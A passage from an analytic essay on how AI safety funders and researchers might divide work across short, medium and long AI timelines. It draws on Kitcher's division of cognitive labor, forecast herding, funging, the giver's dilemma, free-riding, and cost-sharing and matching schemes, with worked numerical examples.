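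Faster research won't speed up every step, either. Epoch AI, a research group, argues that progress depends on how well people can divide and coordinate research as well as on how much of it they can pay for. It argues that this applies to teams of AI agents too. One commenter on Vladimir_Nesov's post gave the example of aging research, which needs decades of data on slow processes. Starting to collect that data now would help even if AI did all the analysis. Changing laws, building careers and earning public trust probably involve similar delays.

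The handoff may also have to happen quickly. In Gan's model, 18 months pass between the arrival of an automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts. Safety knowledge gained early in that period reduces the danger throughout the rest of it, so the company should usually devote more computing power to safety research, relative to serving customers, at the start than at the end. Waiting can be better if safety research is rapidly becoming more productive. The model covers only one company's computing power, but people deciding what to leave to AI face a similar trade-off. Waiting makes sense for work that later systems will do much better and can finish before the danger arrives.

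## What if actors disagree about when AI will arrive?

Two funders who disagree about when AI will arrive will often cover both short and long timelines between them, even if neither is trying to balance the field. If they respond to each other's spending, each may be able to fund a single range of timelines without leaving a gap. But this works only if their forecasts really differ. Many people in AI safety seem to take their dates from the same few forecasters, so the field probably has far fewer independent opinions about timelines than it has people.

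### Two funders with different forecasts

Suppose two funders have $10 million each. Returns are logarithmic and leverage is equal, so each funder wants to divide the money between short and long timelines in proportion to their probabilities. The first gives short timelines a 70% chance and the second gives them 30%. If each splits its own $10 million by its own forecast, the first spends $7 million on short timelines and $3 million on long ones, and the second does the reverse. Together they spend $10 million on each.

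Now suppose each adjusts its spending in response to the other's. The first wants $14 million of the combined $20 million to go to short timelines, but only $10 million does, so it moves its remaining $3 million there from long timelines. The second wants only $6 million to go to short timelines, so it moves its $3 million from there to long timelines. The first now funds only short timelines and the second only long ones, but the total is still $10 million on each.

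Specializing therefore doesn't reduce coverage, and any gain in skill is an added benefit. A funder that deals with one kind of work gets to know the researchers and can judge their proposals better. If each dollar then buys 10% more work, the two funders get $11 million worth of work on each timeline.

The totals match because the two forecasts are equally far from 50%, on opposite sides. Other pairs of forecasts give different results.

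| Chance of short timelines (first / second funder) | Total if each follows its own forecast, $m (short / long) | Total if each responds to the other, $m (short / long) | What the second funder then spends, $m (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| 70% / 50% | 12 / 8 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| 70% / 60% | 13 / 7 | 12 / 8 | 2 / 8 |
| 80% / 70% | 15 / 5 | 14 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
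| 70% / 70% | 14 / 6 | 14 / 6 | anything from 4 / 6 to 10 / 0 |

In the third row, the second funder thinks AI will probably arrive early, but it spends 80% of its money on long-timeline work because the first funder already pays for most of the short-timeline work it wants. Anyone who inferred its forecast from its grants would wrongly conclude that it expects AI to arrive late.

In the last row the funders agree, and many divisions of the work give the same total. They can no longer use their forecasts to decide who should do what, so they have to divide the work by skill or by talking to each other. Their budgets also matter, because a much larger funder could offset whatever the smaller one did.

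### Why a community may want dissenters

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined eighteenth-century chemists choosing between an old theory of burning, based on a supposed substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose an experiment at noon lowered the old theory's probability from 51% to 49%. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry as soon as the news spread. Anyone who cared about the profession's long-run success would want some of them to keep working on the old theory.

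Kitcher modeled this with N chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. If the two methods can't both succeed, the community should choose the number n using the first method to maximize

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' chances of success with that many people.

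Suppose 100 chemists can choose between two methods, a better one with at most a 60% chance of success and a worse one with at most 30%. Returns diminish, so 30 people are enough to realize 95% of either method's potential. If all 100 use the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. If about 53 use the better method and 47 use the worse one, the chance rises to 89%. But chemists who each considered only which method was better would all choose the first.

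Kitcher shows that a community of selfish chemists can do better than a community of high-minded ones. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. Some chemists will then leave the crowded method because they would have fewer rivals on the other one. They settle at about 68 on one method and 32 on the other, which brings the community's chance of success within one percentage point of the best possible.

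Kitcher's simplifying assumption that only one approach can succeed fits AI timelines well. AI will first arrive in only one range of dates, so a bet on early arrival and a bet on late arrival can't both be right. His assumption that researchers compete for a prize fits less well. Someone who correctly prepares for AI in 2028 may have little time to enjoy the credit, and if the preparations fail, there may be nobody left to give it. Ambition therefore probably does less to spread people across approaches in AI safety than in chemistry, so dividing the work depends more on people disagreeing about timelines.

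Kitcher also sees value in stubbornness. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents could not move, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory that they do. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology. Stubborn people do spread a field's work across more theories, but a field may have too many or too few of them, and they may be stubborn about the wrong things.

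A method may also need a minimum number of people before it has much chance of success. If so, one person who switches to it achieves little, and a large community can get stuck with everyone using the same method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team to the new method. Similarly, a lone researcher who thinks AI will arrive in 2045 can't build a new academic field, but a funder that pays for a dozen people might.

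Kitcher's chemists know how many people use each method and how likely each method is to work, which he admits is an idealization. *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) argues that the assumptions in his model, and in a later one by Michael Strevens, are unrealistic. In simulations with weaker assumptions, the original results did not hold up, and under some conditions they were qualitatively reversed.

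The two-funder example has a similar weakness. If both funders give short timelines a 70% chance, and each wrongly assumes that the other is covering long ones, they will put all $20 million into short timelines.

Later work suggests that communities need more than self-interest to divide labor well. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also affect whether a community reaches a good division. The review essay *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* finds that many of the benefits of dividing the work come from differences between the people doing it. Disagreement about when AI will arrive may therefore be useful, but someone still has to check how it distributes the work.

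### Bets between people who disagree

Funders who disagree could also make an agreement that depends on who turns out to be right. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties, such as two countries, that share control of a machine but have different goals and beliefs. He called a plan for the machine Pareto optimal, or efficient, if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. He proved that an efficient plan must change the weight it gives each party's goals as evidence comes in:

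weight of party j now ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(what the machine has observed so far),

where wⱼ is party j's starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to those observations. In words, the party whose predictions come true gains influence.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain the result with a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Sharing it equally gives each of them 20. If Alice instead gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No plan that keeps the weights fixed can give both of them 27.

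The funders could do something similar. Suppose they put $10 million into a joint reserve for 2030, when they will know which of them was right about short timelines. They want to spend it on different causes, each with logarithmic returns. If they start with equal weights, an efficient agreement would give $7 million to the funder who was right and $3 million to the other. Since each is 70% confident of being right, each would expect to control 0.7 × $7 million + 0.3 × $3 million = $5.8 million, compared with $5 million under an even split.

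If the two funders want the same outcome and disagree only about dates, they should act on a weighted average of their forecasts and update it as evidence arrives. With equal weights, the average of 70% and 30% is 50%, so a merged fund would spend $10 million on each timeline, just as the separate funders did.

Such agreements may be hard to keep. Critch and Russell point out that these agreements can help only if both parties are willing to honor them after the loser knows it has lost. An efficient plan also isn't necessarily fair, since it might serve only one party.

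Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has evidence that Alice hasn't seen, she should want to learn it before betting against him, and might give up some control of the machine to get it. Funders should therefore compare their reasons before they bet or specialize based on a disagreement. If they end up with the same forecast, neither will gain influence by predicting better, so the weights stay fixed.

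### How many independent forecasts are there?

The field may have little independent disagreement to draw on. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, suggested that everything the community knew about timelines might come from about ten people. If members treat each other's estimates as independent, they count the same evidence many times and become too confident. People who mostly talk to each other may also converge on a date without good reason.

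One commenter on the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and said they had heard this from smart people they trusted. The commenter traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people repeating his forecast had added no evidence to it.

Even partial overlap between forecasts greatly reduces the benefit of averaging them. If 100 equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

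The same post led to a survey of 91 forum users. *Deference on AI timelines* reported the results in March 2023. Respondents ranked the three people whose views on timelines they deferred to most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers. The survey's organizers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

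This is weak evidence of herding, because the respondents chose to take part and many said they relied on their own judgment. But people may like to think they have their own view, and it can be hard to tell whether they do. Someone who hears a date along with technical reasons for it may believe they are judging the reasons when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The survey is also four years old, and different people are probably the most influential now.

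The field still relies on shared sources. The AI Futures Project's large revision in November 2026 and Mowshowitz's commentary on it were both based on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. If that estimate is wrong, both forecasts are probably wrong in the same direction.

Opinion outside AI safety looks broader. According to *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about surveys of AI researchers, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But full automation is a very demanding milestone, and people who forecast late dates have a poor recent record. The earlier dates given within AI safety could reflect better knowledge, but they could also reflect who joins the field, because people who expect AI to arrive late have less reason to work on its dangers now.

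Funders can lose more when they share an error than when they err in opposite directions. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of short timelines, but both funders follow the same forecaster, who says 80%. They will spend $16 million on short timelines and $4 million on long ones, whether or not they respond to each other. With logarithmic returns, this does only as much good as splitting $16 million equally between the two, so the error costs them the equivalent of $4 million. If one funder believed 80% and the other 20%, each would be just as wrong, but together they would spend $10 million on each timeline and lose nothing.

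People can also be too quick to dismiss outsiders. Another commenter on the 2022 post warned of "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety become more confident that general AI is close after hearing a well-known skeptic say that current methods can't produce it. The commenter thought the field might also be ignoring whole disciplines, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. Adding a few forecasters from those disciplines might help more than adding many from inside the field.

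### Whose forecast should a person act on?

Ord's argument for broad forecasts in *Broad Timelines* also supports some deference to others, because when someone disagrees with an equally well-informed person, the other person has the better judgment about half the time.

Ord compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot. He thinks simply mixing the three distributions is a reasonable approach. If one forecaster's median is 2030 and another's is 2050, averaging the medians gives 2040 and hides the disagreement, while mixing the distributions still gives weight to both early and late arrival.

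One commenter thought Ord's forecast was too broad and should have been at least as narrow as Eli Lifland's. Forecasters with better track records probably deserve more weight. But other people's forecasts can change a planner's decision even if the planner gives them much less than equal weight.

In the earlier example, 600 people work on short timelines, 300 on medium and 100 on long. A newcomer whose own analysis gives those timelines 80%, 10% and 10% should work on short ones, where her expected contribution is 0.8/600, or about 0.0013, compared with 0.1/100, or 0.001, on long ones. If she mixes in a second forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% and gives it more than about 12% of the weight, she should work on long timelines instead. A newcomer who started at 50%, 30% and 20% should work on long timelines with or without the second forecast. The headcounts are invented, but deferring matters most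 to someone with an extreme forecast or a close decision.

In a footnote to his comment on *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt distinguishes the forecast a person acts on from the one they announce. He usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades", though he finds it hard to separate that view from the one he holds after deferring. Deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, and raises his probability of very short timelines. He doesn't think this makes much difference to his advice.

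His practice makes sense for the field. Suppose one forecaster says 70%, another says 30%, and eight people repeat the first one's figure. A listener who averages all ten gets 66%. If the eight had said whom they were following, the listener could have averaged the two original forecasts and got 50%. People should therefore usually plan around the forecast they reach after deferring to others, but share the one they held before, or say whose view they have adopted.

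If everyone deferred fully and ended up with the same forecast, only their skills, jobs and contacts would give people a reason to focus on different timelines. The field could still cover every range of dates, because people who share a broad forecast can see which ranges have too few workers. But some people would have to keep making independent forecasts, or the shared forecast would soon not be worth deferring to.

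A person's own view can still help when the choice is close. Suppose two equally skilled researchers both plan around a 50% chance of short timelines, and the field needs one more person preparing for early arrival and one more preparing for late arrival. If the first researcher's own analysis had pointed to 70% and the second's to 30%, the first should probably take the early scenario and the second the late one. Each has likely thought harder about the scenario she considers more plausible, and will likely notice more of what needs doing in it.

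## When does relying on other people's hedges become free-riding?

Relying on someone else's hedge is free-riding when several actors all want the hedge, each leaves it to the others, and they end up with less of it than any of them would like. Funders with the same aims and forecasts who cover different AI timelines are dividing the work. Two funders who disagree about timelines may draw money away from each other's preferred ones, and one may resent it. But neither is free-riding if no other division of the money would suit them both better.

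Funders with the same aims only need to know each other's plans in order to fund the hedge adequately, but in true free-riding, funders can know each other's plans perfectly and still underfund it.

### Funders who agree

Funders who want the same thing belong to what 80,000 Hours calls a "shared aims" community. People in most groups help each other because they expect something in return, at least eventually, but in a shared aims community, helping someone else succeed already achieves something the helper wants. A funder that covers short timelines can pass a promising applicant to one that covers long timelines without asking for a favor in return or checking that it gets one. 80,000 Hours calls this "trade+".

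The danger in relying on other people's hedges is that you can be wrong about who is covering what. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the example of two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can each use $10,000. If each donor picks a charity at random, there is a 50% chance that they pick the same one, leaving it with more than it can spend well and the other with nothing.

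If three funders each pick one of three timeline ranges at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one range gets nothing. With ten funders, the chance falls to 5%. But both figures assume that funders choose independently. If all ten reason that somebody else must be preparing for 2045, having more funders doesn't help.

Funders would prevent most of these mistakes if each published a short statement of what it covers and what it has decided to leave to others. They would have to keep these statements up to date. If a funder quietly drops a hedge, others may keep relying on it, which is more dangerous than if the hedge had never existed.

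### A large funder and a small one

Whether two funders with opposite forecasts respond to each other changes the totals when their budgets are unequal, though it made no difference when their budgets were equal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large funder has $15 million and gives short timelines a 70% chance, while a small funder has $5 million and gives them a 30% chance. Both put the remaining probability on long timelines, returns are logarithmic and leverage is equal.

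| Situation | Large funder, $m (short / long) | Small funder, $m (short / long) | Total, $m (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own forecast | 10.5 / 4.5 | 1.5 / 3.5 | 12 / 8 |
| Each responds to the other | 14 / 1 | 0 / 5 | 14 / 6 |
| The small funder finds another $1m | 14.7 / 0.3 | 0 / 6 | 14.7 / 6.3 |
| The large funder hands $1m to the small one | 14 / 0 | 0 / 6 | 14 / 6 |
| The large funder hands over $3m | 12 / 0 | 0 / 8 | 12 / 8 |
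| The small funder hands over all its money | 14 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 6 |

Once the two funders respond to each other, the large funder gets the division it would have chosen if all $20 million were its own. It cuts its long-timeline money from $4.5 million to $1 million because the small funder is already paying for most of the long-timeline work it wants, a response known as funging. Each further dollar the small funder gives to long-timeline work adds only 30 cents there, because the large funder moves 70 cents to short timelines. This continues until the small funder is giving about $6.4 million, when the large funder has no long-timeline money left to move.

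This result is a case of a more general one about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a small redistribution of wealth among the people paying for a public good leaves total contributions unchanged, because those who gain wealth give more and those who lose it give less by the same amount. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of that work, stress that this holds only if the transfers are between contributors and the same people keep contributing. In the table, handing over $1 million changes nothing, but handing over $3 million has an effect because the large funder has only $1 million in long-timeline work and would like to withdraw more.

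The last row is the most discouraging for the small funder, which could give all its money to the large funder without changing the totals. Its $5 million adds to the field's funding, but its opinion about timelines has no effect on how the field divides the money.

Real funders probably don't adjust this precisely. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, a game theorist at Pennsylvania State University, said that many donors enjoy a "warm glow" from contributing personally, so they may keep giving even if someone else would fill the gap. He also thought donors would eventually realize that their gifts made no difference, though it might take them a couple of years.

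The large funder isn't free-riding here, because it doesn't want more long-timeline work than it gets. Moving from 14/6 to 12/8 would make it worse off by its own forecast, but only by as much as losing about 2% of the combined budget. The small funder would benefit as much as if that budget grew by about 17%. If the small funder took its $5 million to another cause, the large one would lose the equivalent of 25% of the combined budget. So the large funder has good reason to make a concession, even if it is sure that its forecast is right.

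### Money that arrives too late

The table assumes that the large funder spends the freed 70 cents, but the funder might save the money instead. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, a 2023 forum post, points out that a foundation may still have much of its money when AGI arrives, and assumes that the money is useless after that. If the foundation spends 5% of its original capital each year and AGI arrives in eight years, it will have spent 40% by then, so each dollar that a small donor frees is worth only 40 cents. In the two-funder example, the small funder's extra dollar would then add 30 cents to work on long timelines and, eventually, 28 cents to work on short ones.

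The post applies this to global health. Gifts to charities that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported were about 55% as cost-effective as they seemed, assuming a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, and around 35% as cost-effective assuming a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030. The post describes the effect as real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. A calculation in the comments that added a period between AGI and the end of useful spending raised the estimate by about five percentage points.

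The same problem could easily arise in AI safety. If a small donor expects AI soon, and their gifts mostly replace those of a slow-spending foundation, they should look for work that the foundation would not have funded.

### The giver's dilemma

Funging also gives people a reason to hide their plans. In *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can give their own money to something else, so each does better by keeping quiet and waiting for the other to pay. Karnofsky's ideal solution was for them to be honest and pay half each.

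GiveWell faced this problem on a larger scale. It was advising Good Ventures, a foundation that expected to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the year and topped up each charity to GiveWell's target, an individual's choice between charities would have had almost no effect, and individuals would have had a reason to wait too. So Good Ventures announced its grants before most people gave. GiveWell also decided not to post frequent updates on donations, and to announce only when a charity seemed sure to receive as much as it could use well.

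One donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million that season, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell accounted for the planned gift, it would ask other donors for $1 million less, and SCI would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed this was fair.

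We can apply the same rule to the two funders. If the large funder knows about the small one's $5 million, long-timeline work gets $6 million. If the small funder stays hidden until the large one has committed its money, that work gets $9.5 million. The midpoint is $7.75 million, so the large funder would give $2.75 million to long-timeline work instead of $1 million. GiveWell's compromise therefore reduces the small funder's incentive to hide but doesn't remove it, because hiding would still get long-timeline work more money.

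Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, thought Alice and Bob could do better than splitting the cost. If they had similar values and trusted each other's judgment, they wouldn't mind who paid for the first charity. One could fund it, and they could work out together where the rest of the money would do the most good. Funders with the same aims should behave this way, and the giver's dilemma mostly disappears for them.

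Waiting for others to pay does harm even when someone eventually does. 80,000 Hours describes donors who each try to be the "donor of last resort", which leaves charities to spend their leaders' time on fundraising and hold larger reserves. The harm would depend on how soon the work is needed. A six-month delay would hardly matter to a university department preparing for 2045, but it could use up much of the time left for a project due by the end of 2027.

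### When everyone wants the hedge and nobody pays

In the giver's dilemma, Alice would rather pay for the charity herself than see it go unfunded. A harder problem arises when each funder likes the hedge but likes its own project slightly more. *Effective altruism and free riding*, a forum post, gives the example of a utilitarian who thinks AI safety is 50% more valuable than work on climate change, and an environmentalist who thinks nature conservation is 50% more valuable than climate work. Neither cares much about the other's favorite. If each decides alone, they give nothing to climate work, although both would be a third better off if they both gave it all their money.

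To apply this to timelines, suppose two funders have $1 million each. One wants to pay for emergency safeguards at AI companies, and the other for a new academic field that would mature in the 2040s. Each values its own project at 10 and the other's at zero. Both would value another $1 million for training computer security experts at 8, because those experts would be useful whenever AI arrived. The table gives the value to the first funder, then to the second.

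| | Second funds the hedge | Second funds its own project |
|---|---|---|
| **First funds the hedge** | 16 / 16 | 8 / 18 |
| **First funds its own project** | 18 / 8 | 10 / 10 |

The first funder gets 2 more by funding its own project, whatever the second does. The same is true of the second, so both fund their own projects and get 10 each, when they could have had 16 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the definition of free-riding.

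More generally, let *a* be the value of a funder's own project, *h* the value of the hedge and *n* the number of funders with equal budgets. Acting alone, each gets *a*. If they all fund the hedge, each gets *n* × *h*. They face a dilemma when

*h* < *a* < *n* × *h*.

If *h* were larger than *a*, each would fund the hedge without any agreement. If *a* were larger than *n* × *h*, they would be right to ignore the hedge.

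One commenter on the post objected that its example depends on causes having similar value, whereas people who have thought hard about priorities often believe their best option is far better than anything they could agree on with others. If each funder's own project is ten times as valuable as the hedge, the condition holds only with more than ten funders, which would make free-riding rare in a field with a handful of large foundations.

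The post's author replied that in a more general model, cooperation almost always brings some gain, though not necessarily a large one. Because returns diminish, even someone who strongly prefers one project will find that the last dollar spent on it does less good than the first dollar spent on the hedge. The table below assumes logarithmic returns and $10 million for each funder. "Ten times" means that, at equal funding, a dollar for the funder's own project would be worth ten times as much as a dollar for the hedge.

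| Own project compared with the hedge | Funders | Hedge gets if each acts alone | Hedge gets if they cooperate | Gain from cooperating, as extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2 | $5.7m | $8.9m | 6% |
| 10 times | 2 | $0.95m | $1.8m | 2% |
| 10 times | 4 | $0.98m | $3.6m | 6% |
| 10 times | 20 | $1.0m | $18.2m | 20% |

The commenter is therefore right about two funders whose favorites are far better than the hedge. They underfund it by almost half, but fixing this would help each of them only as much as having 2% more money, and a few meetings could cost more than that. The objection fails for larger groups. Twenty funders acting alone give the hedge barely more in total than two do, although together they would want to give it 18 times as much.

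### How disagreement can leave a gap in the middle

Funders with the same values can face the same dilemma if they disagree about dates. Suppose one funder gives short timelines a 60% chance and medium ones 40%, and the other gives medium timelines 40% and long ones 60%. Each has $10 million, with logarithmic returns as before. Acting alone, each spends $7.5 million on the range it finds likeliest and $2.5 million on the medium range, which gets $5 million in total. If each instead spent $4 million on the medium range, for a total of $8 million, each would gain as much by its own forecast as from having 6% more money.

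Few people are certain enough to rule out a whole range. But even if each funder gave a 5% chance to the range the other thinks most likely, and took that 5% from the range it thinks most likely itself, the medium range would still get only $5.3 million, and both funders would still prefer it to get $8 million. Opposite forecasts help to cover early and late arrival, but they can leave too little money for a range that everyone considers plausible but not most likely.

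*Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) reaches a similar conclusion for public goods in general, showing that people who contribute voluntarily to several of them typically provide too little overall and the wrong mix.

*Effective altruism and free riding* also warns that people with very different priorities may gain little by cooperating on projects but lose a lot by competing for supporters. A funder that thinks long-timeline work is nearly worthless has a strong reason to persuade the researchers doing it to change fields, and a funder with the opposite view will pay to persuade them to stay. If each spends $2 million and nobody moves, they have wasted $4 million between them. They would do better to agree not to recruit from each other's programs, or to jointly fund research on the question they disagree about.

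### Why keep a promise to hedge?

Funders who make grants every year have a reason to cooperate that they wouldn't have if they made grants only once. 80,000 Hours describes a 1980 tournament, run by Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The highest-scoring program, "tit for tat", cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. A funder could likewise pay for the hedge this year and keep paying only if the other funder also pays.

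Short timelines weaken this incentive. Let *q* be the chance that there will be another round of grants before AI arrives. With two funders, paying for the hedge is the better choice against tit for tat if

*q* ≥ *a*/*h* − 1.

With values of 10 and 8, *q* has to be at least 25%. The top of the AI Futures Project's range is a 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Even then, a funder planning one more round in 2028 would have a 35% chance of reaching it, which is above the threshold. But if the hedge were worth only 6, *q* would have to be at least 67%, and the same funder would do better to break the agreement. People who expect AI very soon may therefore need a firmer arrangement, such as a contract or a joint payment in advance. Shared aims would also help, since a funder that values the other's success has less to gain by breaking the agreement.

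Cooperation also requires a partner who can notice contributions and return them. One commenter on the free-riding post doubted that leaving climate change to others was a prisoner's dilemma, since "the climate change movement" can't notice who contributed and decide to return the favor. A few AI safety foundations whose staff know each other could do so easily. A government that pays for computer security for its own reasons probably wouldn't notice whether a foundation had contributed, so the foundation can rely on that spending without damaging any cooperation. The post gives more weight to the risk that the habit spreads. If everyone learned to look for what others would pay for anyway, projects that many people value a little could lose their support.

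Whether free-riding is wrong is a separate question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists among those asked by moral and political philosophers. According to the post, free-riding is not necessarily irrational or immoral. In the example, a funder that pays for the whole hedge gets 8 instead of 10. It would be hard to blame that funder for stopping if the other refused to join, but easier to blame a funder that turned down a fair offer to share the cost.

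### Sharing the cost

The simplest remedy is for donors to share the cost. 80,000 Hours recommends that donors interested in the same project each cover a share of its funding gap in proportion to their annual giving, up to half of the project's budget so that it doesn't depend on a single donor. This removes the reason to wait for others to give, but the cap can leave the project underfunded. If two funders who give $15 million and $5 million a year both like a project that needs $4 million, their shares are $3 million and $1 million. The cap limits the larger funder to $2 million, so the project is $1 million short.

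Cotton-Barratt and Leather, in preliminary notes from 2016, based the shares on how strongly each donor prefers the project. They considered two donors who agree on the best charity but not on the second best. On a scale where a dollar for the other donor's second choice is worth 0 and a dollar for one's own second choice is worth 1, let *t* be the value of a dollar for the shared favorite. The first donor, A, should then pay

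(1 + *t*ᴬ − *t*ᴮ)/2

of the gap, or all or none of it if the formula gives more than 1 or less than 0. If *t* is 1.6 for the first donor and 1.2 for the second, the first pays 70%. They derived this from a standard theory of bargaining, but they hadn't checked the detailed notes carefully and covered only two donors with well-defined preferences. The formula also rewards a donor for pretending to like the shared project less.

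Splitting can fail if one side doesn't contribute its share. In the 2016 conversation with GiveWell, Ali considered it a defensible approach, but a large funder that pays exactly half may leave a charity with a large gap if small donors give little. The notes describe a compromise in which the funder pays half, waits, and then fills half of whatever gap remains. If a charity needs $10 million and small donors give $3 million, the funder pays $5 million and then another $1 million, so the charity ends up with $9 million. Under this compromise, however, each extra dollar from a small donor raises the total by only 50 cents.

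*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging when gaps carry over across years* (2016) identifies a less obvious flaw in splitting. Suppose a large funder pays half of a charity's remaining gap every year, and any unfilled part carries over to the next. If a small donor gives an extra dollar now, the large funder will give 50 cents less next year and 25 cents less the year after, with the reductions totaling 87.5 cents after three years. Gaps that can't carry over don't have this problem, so splitting works better for an emergency project that must happen in 2027 than for a university endowment that donors could complete at any time.

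80,000 Hours also suggests a threshold, set at the least valuable project the community should fund. A donor who finds a project clearly above the threshold funds it at once, covering up to half or all of its funding gap. Projects get money quickly, and donors have to compare each project only with the threshold. But the donors need to agree on where the threshold is, so this works well only between funders who share a forecast. In the example of the two unequal funders, the one that expects AI late would approve long-timeline projects that the other rejected, and would have to pay for them alone.

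### Disclosing, pooling and matching

Mistakes are the only problem that disclosure fully solves. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who each care most about whichever of their charities is worst funded relative to how much they value it. If these donors repeatedly look at what everyone has given and adjust their own giving, they converge on a division of the money that can't be made better for one donor without making it worse for another. They don't need a central organizer, as long as the charities publish what they receive.

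That result depends on donors wanting a balance between charities. If a donor is happy to accept less for one charity in exchange for more for another, publishing the figures may not lead to an efficient outcome. Most arguments for timeline bets assume this kind of trade-off, because they add up the expected benefits of work aimed at different dates. The two funders who each prefer their own project to the hedge can therefore see each other's accounts every month and still not fund the hedge.

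A pooled fund can pay for the hedge directly, but only by going against some donors' choices. Brandt and colleagues imagine one donor with $900 who supports charities A, B and C, and another with $100 who supports C and D. A central fund that gave each charity $250 would spend at least $150 of the first donor's money on D, which she doesn't support. Their method gives $300 each to A, B and C and $100 to D, so each donor's money goes only to charities that donor supports.

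For the two unequal funders, a pool that weighted each funder's forecast by its contribution would spend $12 million on short timelines and $8 million on long ones. The large funder would prefer to stay out unless the pool made its money go at least 2% further, which better research on grants might achieve. Pooling also leaves fewer people making independent decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks funding in effective altruism is already too concentrated, so pooling money for one shared hedge is probably safer than pooling all of it.

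Matching is more promising for true free-riding. If each funder promised to add more than 25 cents for every dollar the other put into the hedge, a dollar there would be worth more than 8 × 1.25 = 10, and both would prefer it to their own projects. Faias and colleagues report a similar result from economics, that small matching grants always make everyone better off when every potential donor already contributes to a public good. Ali was less enthusiastic about matching for GiveWell, because it would tie a large foundation's spending to the choices of individual donors with different preferences. That objection is weaker when the match covers a single hedge that both sides have agreed they want.

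### Has this happened in AI safety?

None of these works documents an AI safety funder free-riding on another's hedge. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because funders rarely publish what they would have spent if others had spent nothing. Grant records can show that one foundation left a field as another entered, but not whether both wanted more work done there.

A commenter on the free-riding post asked for concrete cases within effective altruism. Its author suggested that people might underfund cooperative norms and shared infrastructure, such as the community's forum and conferences, but was very unsure about many of the examples. The author also thought the community had probably solved most of its internal free-riding problems by emphasizing cooperation.

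The best-documented case of funging is still GiveWell's, in global health. Closer to AI, *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post from March 2026, discusses the prospect of Anthropic employees giving large amounts of equity to charity and warns of a collective action problem if everyone pitches to them directly. That problem comes from too many people competing for the same donors rather than too few paying for a hedge, but new donors on that scale would also make it harder for existing funders to know which timelines others will soon cover.

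## How can a small actor find a neglected timeline?

Nobody seems to have sorted the field's work by when it would become useful, so a researcher or small funder who wants to fill a gap has to estimate where the gaps are. Starting with particular projects is usually easier than starting with dates. A timeline may be neglected because there are few good projects for it, and newcomers who all notice the same gap can overfill it.

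### What is known about the field's portfolio

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. These pleas are weak evidence of how the field divides its effort, since people may plead for whatever they think is missing. Delaney has suggested that someone measure how much effort goes towards each timeline. For now, the available figures cover staff, grants and research topics.

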